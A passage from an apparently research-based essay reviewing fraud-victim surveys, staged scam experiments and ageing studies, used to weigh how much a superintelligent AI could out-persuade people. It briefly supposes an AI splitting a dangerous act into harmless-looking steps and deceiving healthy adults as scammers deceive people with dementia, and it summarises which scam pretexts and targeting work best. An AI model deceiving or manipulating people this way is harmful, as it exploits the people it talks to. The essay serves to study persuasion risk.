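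People who doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more fraud incidents. Someone short of money has more reason to hope that a prize is real. But fraud also makes people poorer, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects. Hanoch and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 Americans in which fraud victims scored 8.7% lower on a measure of financial well-being.

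The same doubt applies to beliefs. For a 2025 study that reused the title *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema and colleagues asked 3,087 American adults how they saw authority, wealth and fairness. Of those most convinced that the world is unfair, 25% had lost money to a scam in the past year, against 17% of those least convinced. The researchers had expected people who believe in a just world to be more vulnerable. The gap was wider for the belief that one person's gain is another's loss, at 25% against 14%. After adjustment for race, age, gender and income, both gaps were 21% against 14%.

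DeLiema and colleagues think that people who see the world in black and white may explain away warning signs. But the survey asked about beliefs after the losses, and losing one's savings to fraud could also lead someone to conclude that the world is unfair. Deference to authority made no difference, which is a little surprising because many scammers pose as officials. The sample was an online panel balanced by quotas, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

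### Different scams, different victims

Some of these contradictions shrink when scams are separated by type. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Predicting online fraud victimisation in Australia* (2020) describes an earlier study in which people aged 65 and over were more likely than others to fall for fake lotteries and other advance-fee scams. Dating fraud was most common at ages 45 to 54, while people aged 18 to 24 were more likely to be defrauded in online transactions. Other research that Hanoch and colleagues review found that men were more often victims of investment scams and women of consumer scams.

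The most useful comparison is in *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022), which covers 1,375 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. It divides the scams into four kinds: false opportunities (such as prizes and investments), threats (such as fake tax demands), fake purchases, and phishing. It looks separately at who responded and who lost money.

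People who could not cover a $2,000 emergency were more likely than others to lose money to a false opportunity, but less likely to respond to a threat. Men, people with higher incomes and people who had attended college were also more likely to lose money to false opportunities, though those who had attended college were less likely to respond to phishing. Lonely people were more likely to respond to a false opportunity but no more likely to pay. When the scam was a threat, they were more likely to do both.

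A scammer who could match the scam to the target could therefore defraud more people than a scammer with one script. The matching needn't take much intelligence, since he could do some of it with a list of ages and incomes. The advantage of matching also fits the argument that victims mostly wanted something like the offer already. A person with no interest in investing is hard to defraud with a fake investment, though a fake tax demand may still frighten her.

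In every type of scam where DeLiema and colleagues could study losses (opportunities, threats and fake purchases), people who thought the caller or company seemed "official" were more likely to lose money. They had only six phishing victims, too few to study losses there. The size of this effect is hard to trust, because victims may remember a scammer as convincing partly to explain their own mistake.

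### Victims who say nothing

Few fraud victims go to the police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics puts the share at about 14% in the United States, and FRA puts it at 15% in the EU. In the Netherlands, 11.8% of incidents are reported to the police, according to *Fraud studies into victimization and prevention* (2024), Koning's doctoral thesis.

Victims who report fraud are not typical of all victims. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that more educated victims were more likely to complain, so complaint records will make educated people look more vulnerable than they are. It found no relationship with age, but in Europe FRA found that 11% of victims aged 15 to 24 had told the police, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. Victims with larger losses also report more often. In the European Commission's survey, 21% of people who had experienced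 a scam reported it to someone in authority or to their bank or another organisation, compared with 44% of those who lost more than €50.

Population surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone, but they still depend on people knowing they were defrauded and being willing to admit it. Of the older mail-fraud respondents, 36% reported no fraud in the past year, even though someone at their address had recently mailed money to a scammer. Some of them may have answered truthfully, because the survey was addressed to "Postal Customer" and another member of the household may have sent the money.

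DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, compared the answers of 934 people from this project with the payments that postal inspectors had recorded. Buying lottery tickets and being willing to take financial risks predicted both reported and recorded incidents. Loneliness predicted only reported incidents, while being female and having less social contact predicted only recorded ones. Some of the mismatch may arise because the inspectors recorded mail fraud, while respondents could report other kinds too. Still, the findings on risk-taking held on both measures, which is a reason to trust them more than the finding on loneliness.

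Estimates of how common fraud is vary widely. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan 2021) reports that 1.25% of American adults were victims of personal financial fraud in a year. The FTC's survey for 2017 put the figure at nearly 16%, more than twelve times as high. Different definitions and questions can account for much of the gap. Since they can change the total so much, a difference of a few points between graduates and everyone else could easily come from how the two groups understood the question.

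For the study of superhuman persuasion, the most serious gap in the surveys is undetected fraud. A donor to a bogus charity may never find out, and some victims still believe the scammer after the police and their families have shown them the evidence. The better the deception, the less likely its victims are to report it in a survey, so if a few exceptionally skilled swindlers exist, surveys will tend to miss their most convincing frauds.

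### Whether knowledge or intelligence protects

DeLiema and colleagues found in *Does One Size Fit All?* that financially literate people were less likely to lose money to scams that offer false opportunities. The paper contradicts itself about scams that use threats, listing financial literacy as protective in its results but denying this in its discussion.

In some studies, financial literacy does not protect people from fraud. *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure*, a study of more than 6,000 people in Spain, is one of the few to separate exposure from victimisation. According to a summary by Hanoch and colleagues, it found that people with higher financial literacy received more fraudulent offers and were no less likely to become victims. In a study of more than 4,500 Canadian investors, those with lower literacy were victims less often.

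Three teams even got different answers from the China Household Finance Survey. One found that financially literate people were better at detecting fraud, another found that they were victims more often, and the third found that people with middling financial literacy were victims least often. The first two findings can both be true. People who understand investments may spot more scams and still lose money more often, because they own more, look for opportunities and hear from more swindlers.

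Hanoch and colleagues instead favour overconfidence as the explanation. They argue that education and financial knowledge make people so sure they can spot a scam that they stop looking for warning signs. There is evidence for each part of the argument. In one study, people with more education were more confident that they could detect misinformation, but no better at detecting it. In another, confident older adults were more likely to believe deceptive telemarketing pitches. DeLiema and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as good at handling everyday finances were more likely to lose money to threats.

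However, these results come from different people, and the overconfidence explanation needs all of them to hold in the same people. The 2025 study of beliefs does not support it. In a pilot, DeLiema and colleagues found no link between being a scam victim and a general belief in one's ability to cope with problems, though such a belief can be justified and so is not quite the same as overconfidence. Exposure is a simpler explanation for why educated people report more fraud. Overconfidence is more convincing as a risk in particular scams, such as a fake emergency that a person feels able to handle alone.

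These surveys don't settle whether intelligence protects people from fraud, because they mostly measured schooling, financial knowledge or confidence. The pilot was meant to test a belief about "intelligence", but its scale also measures confidence. Hanoch and colleagues found only a few studies that had tested whether analytical reasoning protects against fraud. Two experiments with broader tests of thinking or decision-making found little or no relation to susceptibility, although studies limited to older adults have found a link with cognitive ability.

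Education is an imperfect stand-in for intelligence, but the two are related, so if intelligence protected people very strongly against fraud, the data should show some difference by education. Among people in the Arizona and Florida figures who faced a fraud attempt, 30.2% of those without a diploma became victims, compared with 21.6% of those who went to graduate school. Even if that difference is real, it is modest for such a wide gap in schooling.

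This is some evidence against the idea that scams succeed because the scammer out-thinks the target, since clever targets should then be much safer. Intelligence does little to protect a target who can't check whether the bank is really calling, and being cleverer may not help the caller much either. But surveys, like other fraud records, cover only the human range of ability.

Knowing about specific scams seems to protect people more than general ability does. DeLiema and colleagues found that having heard of a particular scam reduced vulnerability by up to 86%. Hindsight probably inflates this figure, since people who escaped a scam may feel they knew about it all along. Koning and colleagues also concluded that better knowledge of fraud could make people less susceptible. Such knowledge protects only against tricks that have already been exposed, so a system that kept inventing believable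 new ones could get past it without being more eloquent than today's swindlers.

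## Experiments that send people a fake scam

Researchers can avoid relying on forgetful or ashamed victims by staging a harmless scam and watching who complies. They also know exactly what each target received. But they can't take anyone's savings, so these experiments cover only the first, small steps of a scam. In many of them, researchers only ask people what they would do.

### A call from an invented agency

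Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, staged an impostor scam against 644 older adults in the Chicago area, whose average age was 85.6. All of them belonged to a long-running study of ageing at Rush University Medical Center and took cognitive tests every year. They had consented to the ageing study but not to the scam, because asking them would have given it away.

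The Rush team and the investor education foundation of FINRA, a body that oversees American stockbrokers, invented a government agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force. In October and November 2021 they posted each participant two letters about a possible breach of a file linked to pension and health benefits. The letters asked people to confirm their details by phone or on a website. The 223 participants with an email address on file got the same message by email. An agent also tried to phone every participant twice to ask whether they had authorised unusual activity.

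In all, 186 people answered a call and 17 rang the number themselves. Yu and colleagues classed 97 of these 203 people as sceptical because they gave away no personal information and either questioned the caller or refused to cooperate. They classed the other 106 as "converted".

The word "converted" makes the result sound worse than it was. Participants counted as converted if they gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which American institutions often use to check identity. But they also counted if they merely confirmed that they had not changed their name or address, or talked to the agent without showing any scepticism. Nearly three-quarters of the converted group, or about 12% of all 644 participants, gave personal information. Close to 5% of all participants gave the Social Security digits.

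The headroom depends heavily on which of these outcomes counts as success. Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 106 (52%) converted, so even a perfect persuader could have raised that number by a factor of only 1.9. About 38% gave personal information, which leaves room for a 2.6-fold increase. Roughly 15% gave the Social Security digits, so a perfect persuader could have gotten them from six or seven times as many people.

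Counting all 644 participants, conversions could have risen sixfold. Most of that increase would have to come from the 441 people who neither answered nor called, and so never heard the agent. A better letter might have prompted more of them to call, since the letters and emails together produced only 17 calls. Twelve of those 17 callers converted, compared with about half of the people who answered the phone, probably because people who call a number in a letter already partly believe the letter.

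An ordinary agent with a simple script therefore got some cooperation from about half the people they reached. This is a high rate for so little skill, but the request was also very small. Yu and colleagues think real fraudsters would do better, because they apply pressure and pose as agencies that exist. The agent in the experiment did not use high-pressure tactics, so nobody knows how many of the 97 sceptics would have given in to a caller who did. Some may only have asked what the task force was, which was enough to count as scepticism, and a skilled fraudster would have had an answer ready.

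### Who cooperated

Education, income, age, loneliness and trust in other people did not differ detectably between the people who converted, the sceptics and those who never answered, though the converted group had slightly more schooling than the sceptics (16.4 years against 15.7). Seven of the 106 people who converted said they had been victims of fraud before, compared with 12 of the 97 sceptics.

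Yu and colleagues did find differences in three other traits. The converted group scored lowest on scam awareness and answered 73% of financial literacy questions correctly, compared with 80% for the sceptics. The sceptics had the highest cognitive scores, but they differed clearly only from the people who never answered. Only 4% of the sceptics had dementia, compared with 14% of each of the other two groups.

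When the researchers excluded the 82 people with dementia, the differences in financial literacy and cognition were no longer statistically significant, but the difference in scam awareness remained. The scam worked about as often among people without dementia as in the full sample. Of the 184 who spoke to the agent, 91 (49%) converted.

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of intelligence. The participants were also unusually well educated, which makes differences in schooling harder to detect. Still, these results agree with the surveys, in which knowing about scams protected people more than general ability did. But the awareness scores may partly reflect habit. An established scale of scam susceptibility includes a question about whether people usually listen to telemarketers. If the awareness scores came from similar questions, we would expect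 low scorers to stay on the line.

Other fake scams suggest that some people are persistently easier to persuade. *The psychology of scams* (2009), which University of Exeter psychologists wrote for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator, found that people who had responded to one scam were consistently more interested in responding again. It estimated that this group made up 10% to 20% of the population. Many had successful careers and made good decisions in other parts of life, and the researchers thought they were too open to persuasion. The Chicago result for past victims does not fit this, but only 19 people in the two groups that spoke to the agent had reported being victims before.

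### Changing the letter

Because Yu and colleagues used only one script, they could not test whether a better one would have worked on more people. Other researchers have kept the basic offer the same and varied how the scammer presents it. If skilled presentation matters a lot, some versions should work much better than others.

The Exeter psychologists posted 10,000 fake prize letters in eight versions, which varied in whether they had official-looking markings, a very large or moderate prize, and an emotional trigger. The plainest version, with a moderate prize and no official markings or emotional trigger, drew the most replies. It got 148, while the others got between 109 and 128 each, but the differences were not statistically significant.

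A mailing of that size should have revealed even fairly small effects. But a "reply" meant returning a questionnaire to the researchers in a prepaid envelope, not trying to claim a prize, so someone who found the letter ridiculous might have replied to say so. The order of the papers in the envelope made a clearer difference than the content of the letter. When the fake offer was on top, 525 people replied, compared with 422 when the research letter was on top.

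An average can also hide a minority who respond strongly. *Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money* (Fischer, Lea and Evans, 2013) compared people who had complied with scams with people who had not. Those who had complied reacted more strongly to very large prizes, felt more pleasure at the thought of winning and relied more on signs of official authority. A scammer who writes to a million people can profit from features that persuade only a few of them.

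Wood, Liu and colleagues, in *Call to Claim your Prize*, built their letter from 25 real scam letters that had deceived victims. They showed it to 211 American adults online and asked how likely they were to call an "activation number" to claim the prize. Half the letters named Target, Costco and Walmart as the source of the recipient's details, while the rest mentioned only "our vendor". Half gave a firm deadline, and the rest urged people to act as soon as possible.

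The researchers had expected 5% to 10% of people to be willing to call, but 49% said they were at least somewhat likely to. Neither the famous names nor the deadline had an overall effect. After the researchers adjusted for everything else they had measured, letters with a deadline but no famous names scored almost a point lower on a seven-point scale than letters with both. This is weak evidence that the names worked, because it was only one of several comparisons.

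In later experiments the team varied whether the letter's style was "hot" or "cold". *Consumers’ response to mass market scam solicitations* (Klapatch, Hanoch and colleagues, 2022) calls colourful, fun letters "hot" and businesslike ones "cold". According to the figures in *Why Comply* (Wood, 2024), style made no difference in the first experiment, with 293 people, or the second, with 299. The size of the prize made no difference in the second experiment either, although one version offered $500,000 and another $50,000.

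Klapatch and colleagues used more realistic material. They sorted 215 real scam letters into four types by their colour, emotional language, prizes and sense of urgency, then showed each of 281 people a typical letter of one type. Intention to send money did not differ significantly between the types, but only 2% of people intended to send any, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Interest did differ, with sixteen people interested in the cold, businesslike letter and only four in the most emotional one, from groups of broadly similar size. The letters also differed in the prize they offered and the fee they asked for, so tone may not be the reason.

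Taken at face value, these results count against the proportional claim, because the techniques that books on persuasion recommend seem to have very little effect. One reason for caution is that the experiments with online volunteers were small. The first prize-letter experiment had 211 participants. By a rough calculation, a straight comparison between the two halves of that group would miss a true difference of 0.7 points about three times in ten. The same researchers later found an effect of that size when they added a $5 fee.

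The changes were also slight. Wood and colleagues accept that naming Walmart in one sentence is a weak test of authority, and the change is much smaller than the difference between a clumsy swindler and a brilliant one. The same few researchers wrote all the versions, imitating the same kind of letter. The experiments show that adding a stock persuasion technique to an existing scam may gain little, but they didn't test how much a much better writer would gain by starting from scratch.

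The pretext of a phishing email can greatly affect how many people click on its link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. The employees did not know the emails were tests. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update an email password, while about 31% clicked on one about the employer's holiday policy.

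A good pretext is part of a scam's structure, but finding one takes some ability. Someone had to guess that hospital staff would care about their holidays. A clever scammer might find such a topic sooner, but a less clever one could try ten and keep the best. This is one reason cheap AI-written messages could help ordinary fraudsters.

### Whether it seems worth a try

The best predictors of willingness to respond were how risky and how beneficial people thought responding would be. In Wood and colleagues' first prize-letter experiment, these two ratings accounted for 45% of the variation in willingness beyond what the other measures accounted for. Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, found the same pattern when they showed 210 people four fake pandemic offers and one real advertisement for face masks.

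This finding is less informative than it sounds, because someone who has just said she would probably call is likely to rate calling as safe and worthwhile, if only to be consistent. The ratings and the intention may measure nearly the same thing. Even if perceived risk does drive the decision, persuaders can try to change it. In the prize-letter experiments, a few changes of wording failed to make people more willing, which leaves open whether a long conversation could.

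Education did not have a consistent effect. People with more education were less willing to claim the prize in the experiment by Wood and colleagues, but more willing to respond to the COVID-19 offers. Wood's team suggested that educated people may be drawn to other scams, such as investment fraud, which fits the survey evidence that different scams have different kinds of victims.

In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021) showed 701 people a letter about a $500,000 prize. Only 25% thought it was genuine, but 43% were willing to call, so at least 18% of the sample were willing to call even though they did not think the letter was genuine.

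Calling despite suspicions is more reasonable than it looks if the call seems to carry little risk. Some of the victims whom the Exeter psychologists interviewed had treated their scam as a long-odds gamble, knowing something was wrong but hoping it might be real. One participant in the later experiments by Wood's team thought that if the letter was fake, calling would be "just a waste of time and that's all". Wood, Hengerer and colleagues (2023), in *Why comply*, found that people's confidence that they could control what happened next predicted how they rated the risks and benefits. They expected to notice if things went wrong and stop in time.

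A scammer therefore only needs such people to think they have nothing to lose by calling to find out whether the prize exists. Once they call, the scammer can pressure them in a live conversation and, even if this attempt fails, sell their phone number to other scammers.

Asking for money makes people less willing to respond. In their second experiment, Wood and colleagues gave 291 people a letter with no fee, a $5 fee or a $100 fee. Average willingness to call was 3.2 out of 7 without a fee, 2.5 with the $5 fee and 2.4 with the $100 fee. Adding a $5 fee reduced willingness far more than raising the fee from $5 to $100, perhaps because any fee makes people suspicious.

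The table compares the requests in these experiments. The first four rows show what people said they would do, and the last two show what they did.

| Experiment | Request | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, first experiment | Call a number to claim a prize | 49% |
| Nolte and colleagues | Call a number to claim a prize | 43% |
| Wood and colleagues, second experiment | Call, with a fee of $0, $5 or $100 | 26% |
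| Klapatch and colleagues | Send a fee to claim a prize | 2% |
| Yu and colleagues, people who spoke to the agent | Give personal information | About 38% |
| Yu and colleagues, people who spoke to the agent | Give part of a Social Security number | About 15% |

The samples and letters differed, so the exact gaps between rows mean little. But fewer people agreed when the request was more obviously costly. In the experiment by Klapatch and colleagues, 13% of the sample were interested in the prize, and 2% of the same sample would pay for it.

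Stated intentions could overstate or understate how many people would fall for a real scam. Saying "I would call" takes no effort, and Wood's team suspected that the university connection made their letter seem more trustworthy than a real one. The researchers also paid participants to read the letter, including people who would throw a real one away unread. But a survey cannot put anyone under pressure, and some people who say on a questionnaire that they would not send money might send it after an hour on the phone with a frightening or charming caller.

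None of these experiments followed people beyond the first few steps, and a persuader's skill may matter most after that. A persuader can make a small request to prepare the way for a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. The prize letters tested the first request, and people's readiness to grant small requests is weak evidence of how many will go on to hand over their savings or the password to a secure system. An AI system could try to divide a dangerous act into steps that each look harmless, but somebody would still have to take the later steps, when the stakes might be easier to see.

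### Excitement and anger

Fraudsters often try to make their targets excited or afraid. Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions like anger* describes an experiment that tested whether strong emotion makes people easier to defraud. Researchers made people excited, angry or calm and showed them misleading advertisements. Excitement and anger both made older adults more eager to buy the products, but the excited and angry groups found the advertisements no more believable than the calm group did.

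In the early results, only older adults showed this effect. In the full study, published in 2018, excitement and anger both increased people's intention to buy, and the effect did not differ significantly between young and old. Older people were more inclined to buy than younger people, whatever their emotional state.

The published effect appeared among participants who reached the emotional state the researchers wanted, and was weaker in the rest. Although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, who became excited was not random. People who are easily excited may also buy things more readily, which would make the effect of excitement look larger than it is.

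If the effect is real, it fits badly with Mercier's view that people weigh up what they hear, since these participants wanted the product more without believing the advertisement more. The effect need not conflict with the failure of emotional prize letters, because a colourful page read for a small payment probably doesn't agitate people the way a caller threatening arrest does. A persuader who can respond from moment to moment is also more likely than a letter writer to keep a target agitated. That would favour a skilled talker, though the experiment measured only intentions to buy and did not compare persuaders.

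### Warnings and training

Warning people about a scam before sending them a fake one is another way to learn why scams work. The warning should help a great deal if targets comply mostly because they don't recognise the trick, and less if they comply because the persuader overpowers their judgement.

*Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014) tested whether warnings help people who have already been fraud victims. Scheibe and colleagues warned participants about either the scam they would later be offered or a different one. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer pitched the scam by phone. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer outright. People warned about the same scam more often refused flatly, while those warned about a different one tended to express doubts.

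So the protection extended at least a little beyond the trick people had heard about, which is encouraging because a capable scammer would keep inventing new tricks. But the people who only expressed doubts were still talking, and a real scammer would have kept trying.

Experience also seems to make people warier. In the experiment by Klapatch and colleagues, people who had seen a similar letter before were less interested in the prize and less willing to pay for it. Nolte and colleagues also found that people who had received such an offer in real life were less willing to call. But among these people, those who had responded to the offer were more willing to call this time. Most likely, they were more susceptible to begin with and remained so after losing out once.

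In *Decision-making and vulnerability in a pyramid scheme fraud*, Bosley, Bellemare and colleagues (2019) invited visitors at a state fair to join a pyramid scheme, in which early members profit only if others join after them. Information about the scheme made people less likely to join only if they had been to college or did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that feels right but is wrong. Here reasoning ability protected people only when they also had information about the scheme. That may be why ability made so little difference in Chicago, where participants had no easy way to work out from the call itself that the agency was fake.

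A brief instruction may not be enough to make people more cautious. Nolte and colleagues told half their participants to concentrate on the exact details of the prize letter and the other half to sum up its main point as if for a friend. The researchers expected the second group to be more cautious, but the two groups were about equally willing to call. The study had no group without instructions, so both exercises might have helped, or neither.

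The hospital trial by Ho and colleagues tested training on a much larger scale. Employees who clicked on a fake phishing link saw training material straight away, unless they were in the comparison group. Averaged over the trial, the failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower for trained employees than for untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

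Most people spent very little time on the training page, so the trial measured training as busy staff actually receive it. More careful teaching might work better. But the choice of pretext changed the click rate by almost 30 percentage points, many times the effect of the training. Employees who have learned to distrust password emails may still click on an email about their holidays.

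## Ageing, cognitive decline and elder fraud

The fake-scam experiments mostly compared people with normal cognition, and differences in ability among them had little clear effect on who complied. Old age produces much larger differences, because some people lose lifelong abilities. Research on ageing is therefore the best place to look for evidence that weaker cognition makes people easier to defraud, and it also provides the best argument that a much cleverer mind could defraud anyone.

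### How often older people lose money, and how much

Ross and colleagues (2014), in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, reviewed studies of how common consumer fraud is and found no clear sign that older people are victims more often. Psychologists, like most people, have tended to assume that fraud mainly hurts the old. Across all types of consumer fraud, older people seemed to be victims less often, but Ross and colleagues thought the data too flawed to prove that they are safer. They also warned against inferring real-world fraud rates from laboratory tests of ageing minds, because experience and changes in income, goals and buying habits may protect older people in everyday life.

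Later population surveys mostly agree, since their rates peak in middle age or earlier. In a study described by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022), people aged 25 to 35 engaged with scammers three times as much as older adults did.

DeLiema and colleagues (2018), however, cite a 2013 national survey in which older Americans were both more likely to be targeted and more likely to lose money when targeted. A group that scammers approach more often and that resists less should contain more victims, so this survey conflicts with the others.

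In Japan, by contrast, older adults were the victims in 83.7% of the 16,851 scam cases reported in 2019 (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*). Brains presumably age in much the same way in Japan and the United States, so the difference probably has more to do with which scams are common, whom scammers call and which cases reach the authorities.

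Older adults without cognitive impairment also fall victim to fraud. *Prevalence of Financial Fraud and Scams Among Older Adults in the United States* (Burnes et al., 2017) pooled earlier studies and estimated that about 1 in 18 of them is defrauded each year. The estimate is a useful baseline, but it can't show how much cognitive impairment adds to the risk.

The rate of fraud victimization among older Americans may also be rising. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a long-running American survey of people over 50. The share who said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The survey never defined fraud, so some people may have counted attempts that failed, and most respondents took part in only one wave. If the doubling is real, the most likely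 cause is that more scams, or better ones, reached people, since ageing itself can hardly have changed much in 14 years.

Elderly victims' larger losses in the FTC complaints could mean that scammers had more influence over them, or equally that these victims had more money to take. *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease* (Boyle, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that greater wealth is the likely reason. The size of older people's losses is therefore poor evidence of how easily scammers persuade them.

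### Cognitive decline and susceptibility

The best evidence on cognition comes from the Rush ageing study in Chicago, whose participants later received the impostor calls. Participants take cognitive tests every year, so the researchers can see who is declining and how fast.

*Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2012) tracked the rate of cognitive decline in 420 people without dementia, with an average age of 83.5, over an average of 5.5 years. The participants then completed a short questionnaire measuring their susceptibility to scams. Those who had declined faster were more susceptible, even after adjustment for age, sex, education and starting cognitive score. The result held among the 334 people with no cognitive impairment, so it did not depend on a few participants close to dementia.

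The effect was small, however. A decline one standard deviation faster (a typical difference between participants) raised susceptibility by about as much as being five years older, which the team estimated at about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants' overall cognitive scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in susceptibility, compared with about a third of the variation in a test of financial and healthcare decisions, such as picking the mutual fund that best fits a set of requirements.

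The title also slightly overstates the findings. Boyle and colleagues measured susceptibility only once, at the end of the study, so they could not tell whether it rose as cognition fell. Some of the people who declined fastest may already have been easy to deceive at 50.

Another difficulty is that the questionnaire combines exposure and susceptibility in one score. Answering the phone is a matter of exposure, while listening to the pitch is closer to susceptibility. People rate how far they agree with five statements. Three are about feeling obliged to answer calls from unknown callers, finding it hard to end a call, and usually listening to telemarketers. The other two are that offers that sound too good to be true usually are, and that con artists often target people over 65. The scores do have some connection with behaviour, since they were related to who engaged with the caller in the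 impostor experiment.

In a Chicago study, *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, Han, Barnes and colleagues (2021) matched 296 Black participants with 296 White participants of similar age, sex, education and cognitive ability. The Black participants scored lower on susceptibility to scams, by as much as if they had been 16.1 years younger, despite having lower incomes and knowing less about finance and health. The researchers had expected them to score higher because of the strains of discrimination and unequal access to support.

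In the same statistical model, a difference in cognition of about 1.2 standard deviations would be needed to change the score by that much. Something other than cognitive ability therefore mattered at least as much as a large difference in ability. Almost all of the gap came from the statement about answering the phone to unknown callers. The two groups were about equally willing to listen to a telemarketer once they had picked up. Han and colleagues suggest that people who have learned to expect bad treatment may be more vigilant. If so, vigilance in this case mostly meant not answering the phone, which works equally well however skilled the caller is.

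### Susceptibility before dementia

Susceptibility also seems to rise before other signs of dementia appear. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes a 2019 study that gave the same kind of questionnaire to 935 people without dementia and followed them for about six years, during which 152 developed Alzheimer's dementia. People with low scam awareness at the start had about twice the risk of those with high awareness. Ji and Shroff (2019), in *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia*, report that the risk rose 56% for each extra point on the scale. Among the 264 participants who died during the study, those with low awareness had more of the brain changes that accompany Alzheimer's disease.

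The 2025 study by Boyle and colleagues followed 1,092 people for an average of five years. It estimated that dementia begins at an average age of 90.9 in people highly susceptible to scams and 98.2 in people with low susceptibility. Among the 770 participants whose cognition was fully intact at the start, the estimates were 93.6 and 100.2.

Adjusting for participants' cognitive scores barely changed the result, which is surprising if susceptibility is simply a lack of general ability. Boyle and colleagues think resisting a scam takes social skills that ordinary cognitive tests do not measure well, such as noticing deceit, controlling one's emotions and holding out under pressure. Early disease might damage these skills before it damages memory. This is plausible, but even 19 tests measure ability imperfectly, so the answers about scams could simply reflect a slight general decline that the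 tests missed.

Other Rush research also separates judgement from general ability. In *Discrepancies between cognition and decision making in older adults* (Han, Boyle and colleagues, 2015), 24% of participants had decision-making scores that were out of line with their cognitive scores, some higher than expected and some lower. That share is close to what one should expect, because two scores as closely related as cognition and decision-making were in the 2012 study would differ by more than one standard deviation in a little over a quarter of people. Some of the mismatch will also be ordinary error in the tests.

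### The argument from a cognitive gap

These studies can be used to make a serious argument for the proportional claim. A scammer of ordinary intelligence can deceive a person with dementia fairly easily. This seems to be because the scammer can plan several steps ahead, remember what each of them said and notice when the other is confused, while the victim can do none of these well. A superintelligence might have the same advantages over a healthy adult. It would plan further ahead, remember everything and spot weaknesses in the adult's reasoning that the adult could not see. So it might deceive a healthy adult as easily as a scammer now deceives a person with dementia.

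The argument is better than comparisons with mice or elephants, because both minds are human and both use language. The Rush results also support it. They show that people who decline faster are more susceptible, even among those whom doctors consider healthy, so there is no obvious safe level above which intelligence stops mattering.

The weak point in using studies of cognitive decline to predict what a cleverer persuader could achieve is the assumption that success depends on the gap between the persuader's ability and the target's. If it does, lowering the target's ability has the same effect as raising the persuader's by the same amount, and the studies are evidence of what a cleverer persuader could achieve. But compliance might depend mainly on the target's ability, because certain abilities let a person notice a lie or end a call, and losing them leaves the person open to almost anybody.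 In that case, making the persuader cleverer would not take those abilities away from a healthy target.

In studies of ageing, *T* varies while *P* stays roughly constant. Their main finding is that people with dementia are easier to defraud, which both accounts predict, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Even if susceptibility depends on the gap in cognitive ability between persuader and target, the measured effect is small. In the model by Han and colleagues, a fall of about five standard deviations in cognition would add only one point to the seven-point susceptibility score. A superintelligence might be far more than five standard deviations above us, and a straight line fitted to Chicago pensioners is a poor guide to a gap that large, which nobody has observed.

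### A gap or a lost function

The two accounts can be tested indirectly. If the gap matters, the more general ability people lose, the easier they should be to deceive. If particular functions matter, a person could lose one of them and become easy to deceive while remaining as intelligent as before.

Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012), in *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, compared 18 patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, with 21 patients who had damage elsewhere and 10 healthy people. Asp and colleagues believe that people at first accept whatever they understand, and that this region then helps them to doubt it. All the participants read magazine advertisements based on real ones that the FTC had found misleading, including one that implied that luggage made in Mexico was American.

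On a scale from 1 (believing the misleading claim) to 7 (rejecting it), the patients with frontal damage averaged 3.9, compared with 5.3 for the other patients and 5.1 for the healthy people. They were also the most eager to buy. They stayed more credulous even when the advertisement ended with a disclaimer that contradicted the claim, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. Lower intelligence doesn't explain it either, since their IQ averaged 108.5, slightly above the other patients' 104.7, and their memory was about as good.

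This is the best evidence against the gap account, because the gap in intelligence between advertiser and reader was no larger for the patients who believed more. But the study was small and only measured reactions to printed advertisements, which can't respond to the reader.

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia changes early on how people act and feel towards others. *Socioemotional dysfunction relates to financial exploitation vulnerability in Alzheimer's disease* (Lee, Reeder and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 patients with this condition and 25 with Alzheimer's disease, and found that problems with social and emotional functioning were related to patients' vulnerability to financial exploitation.

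The evidence on memory is less clear. Episodic memory, the memory of particular events, plausibly protects people from fraud, because someone who forgets yesterday's warning from the bank cannot use it today. A superintelligence could not simply remove this ability from a healthy adult. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested whether episodic memory has this protective effect, along with several other ideas. They sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two fake phishing emails a day for 30 days and recorded who opened them, clicked on the links and entered information.

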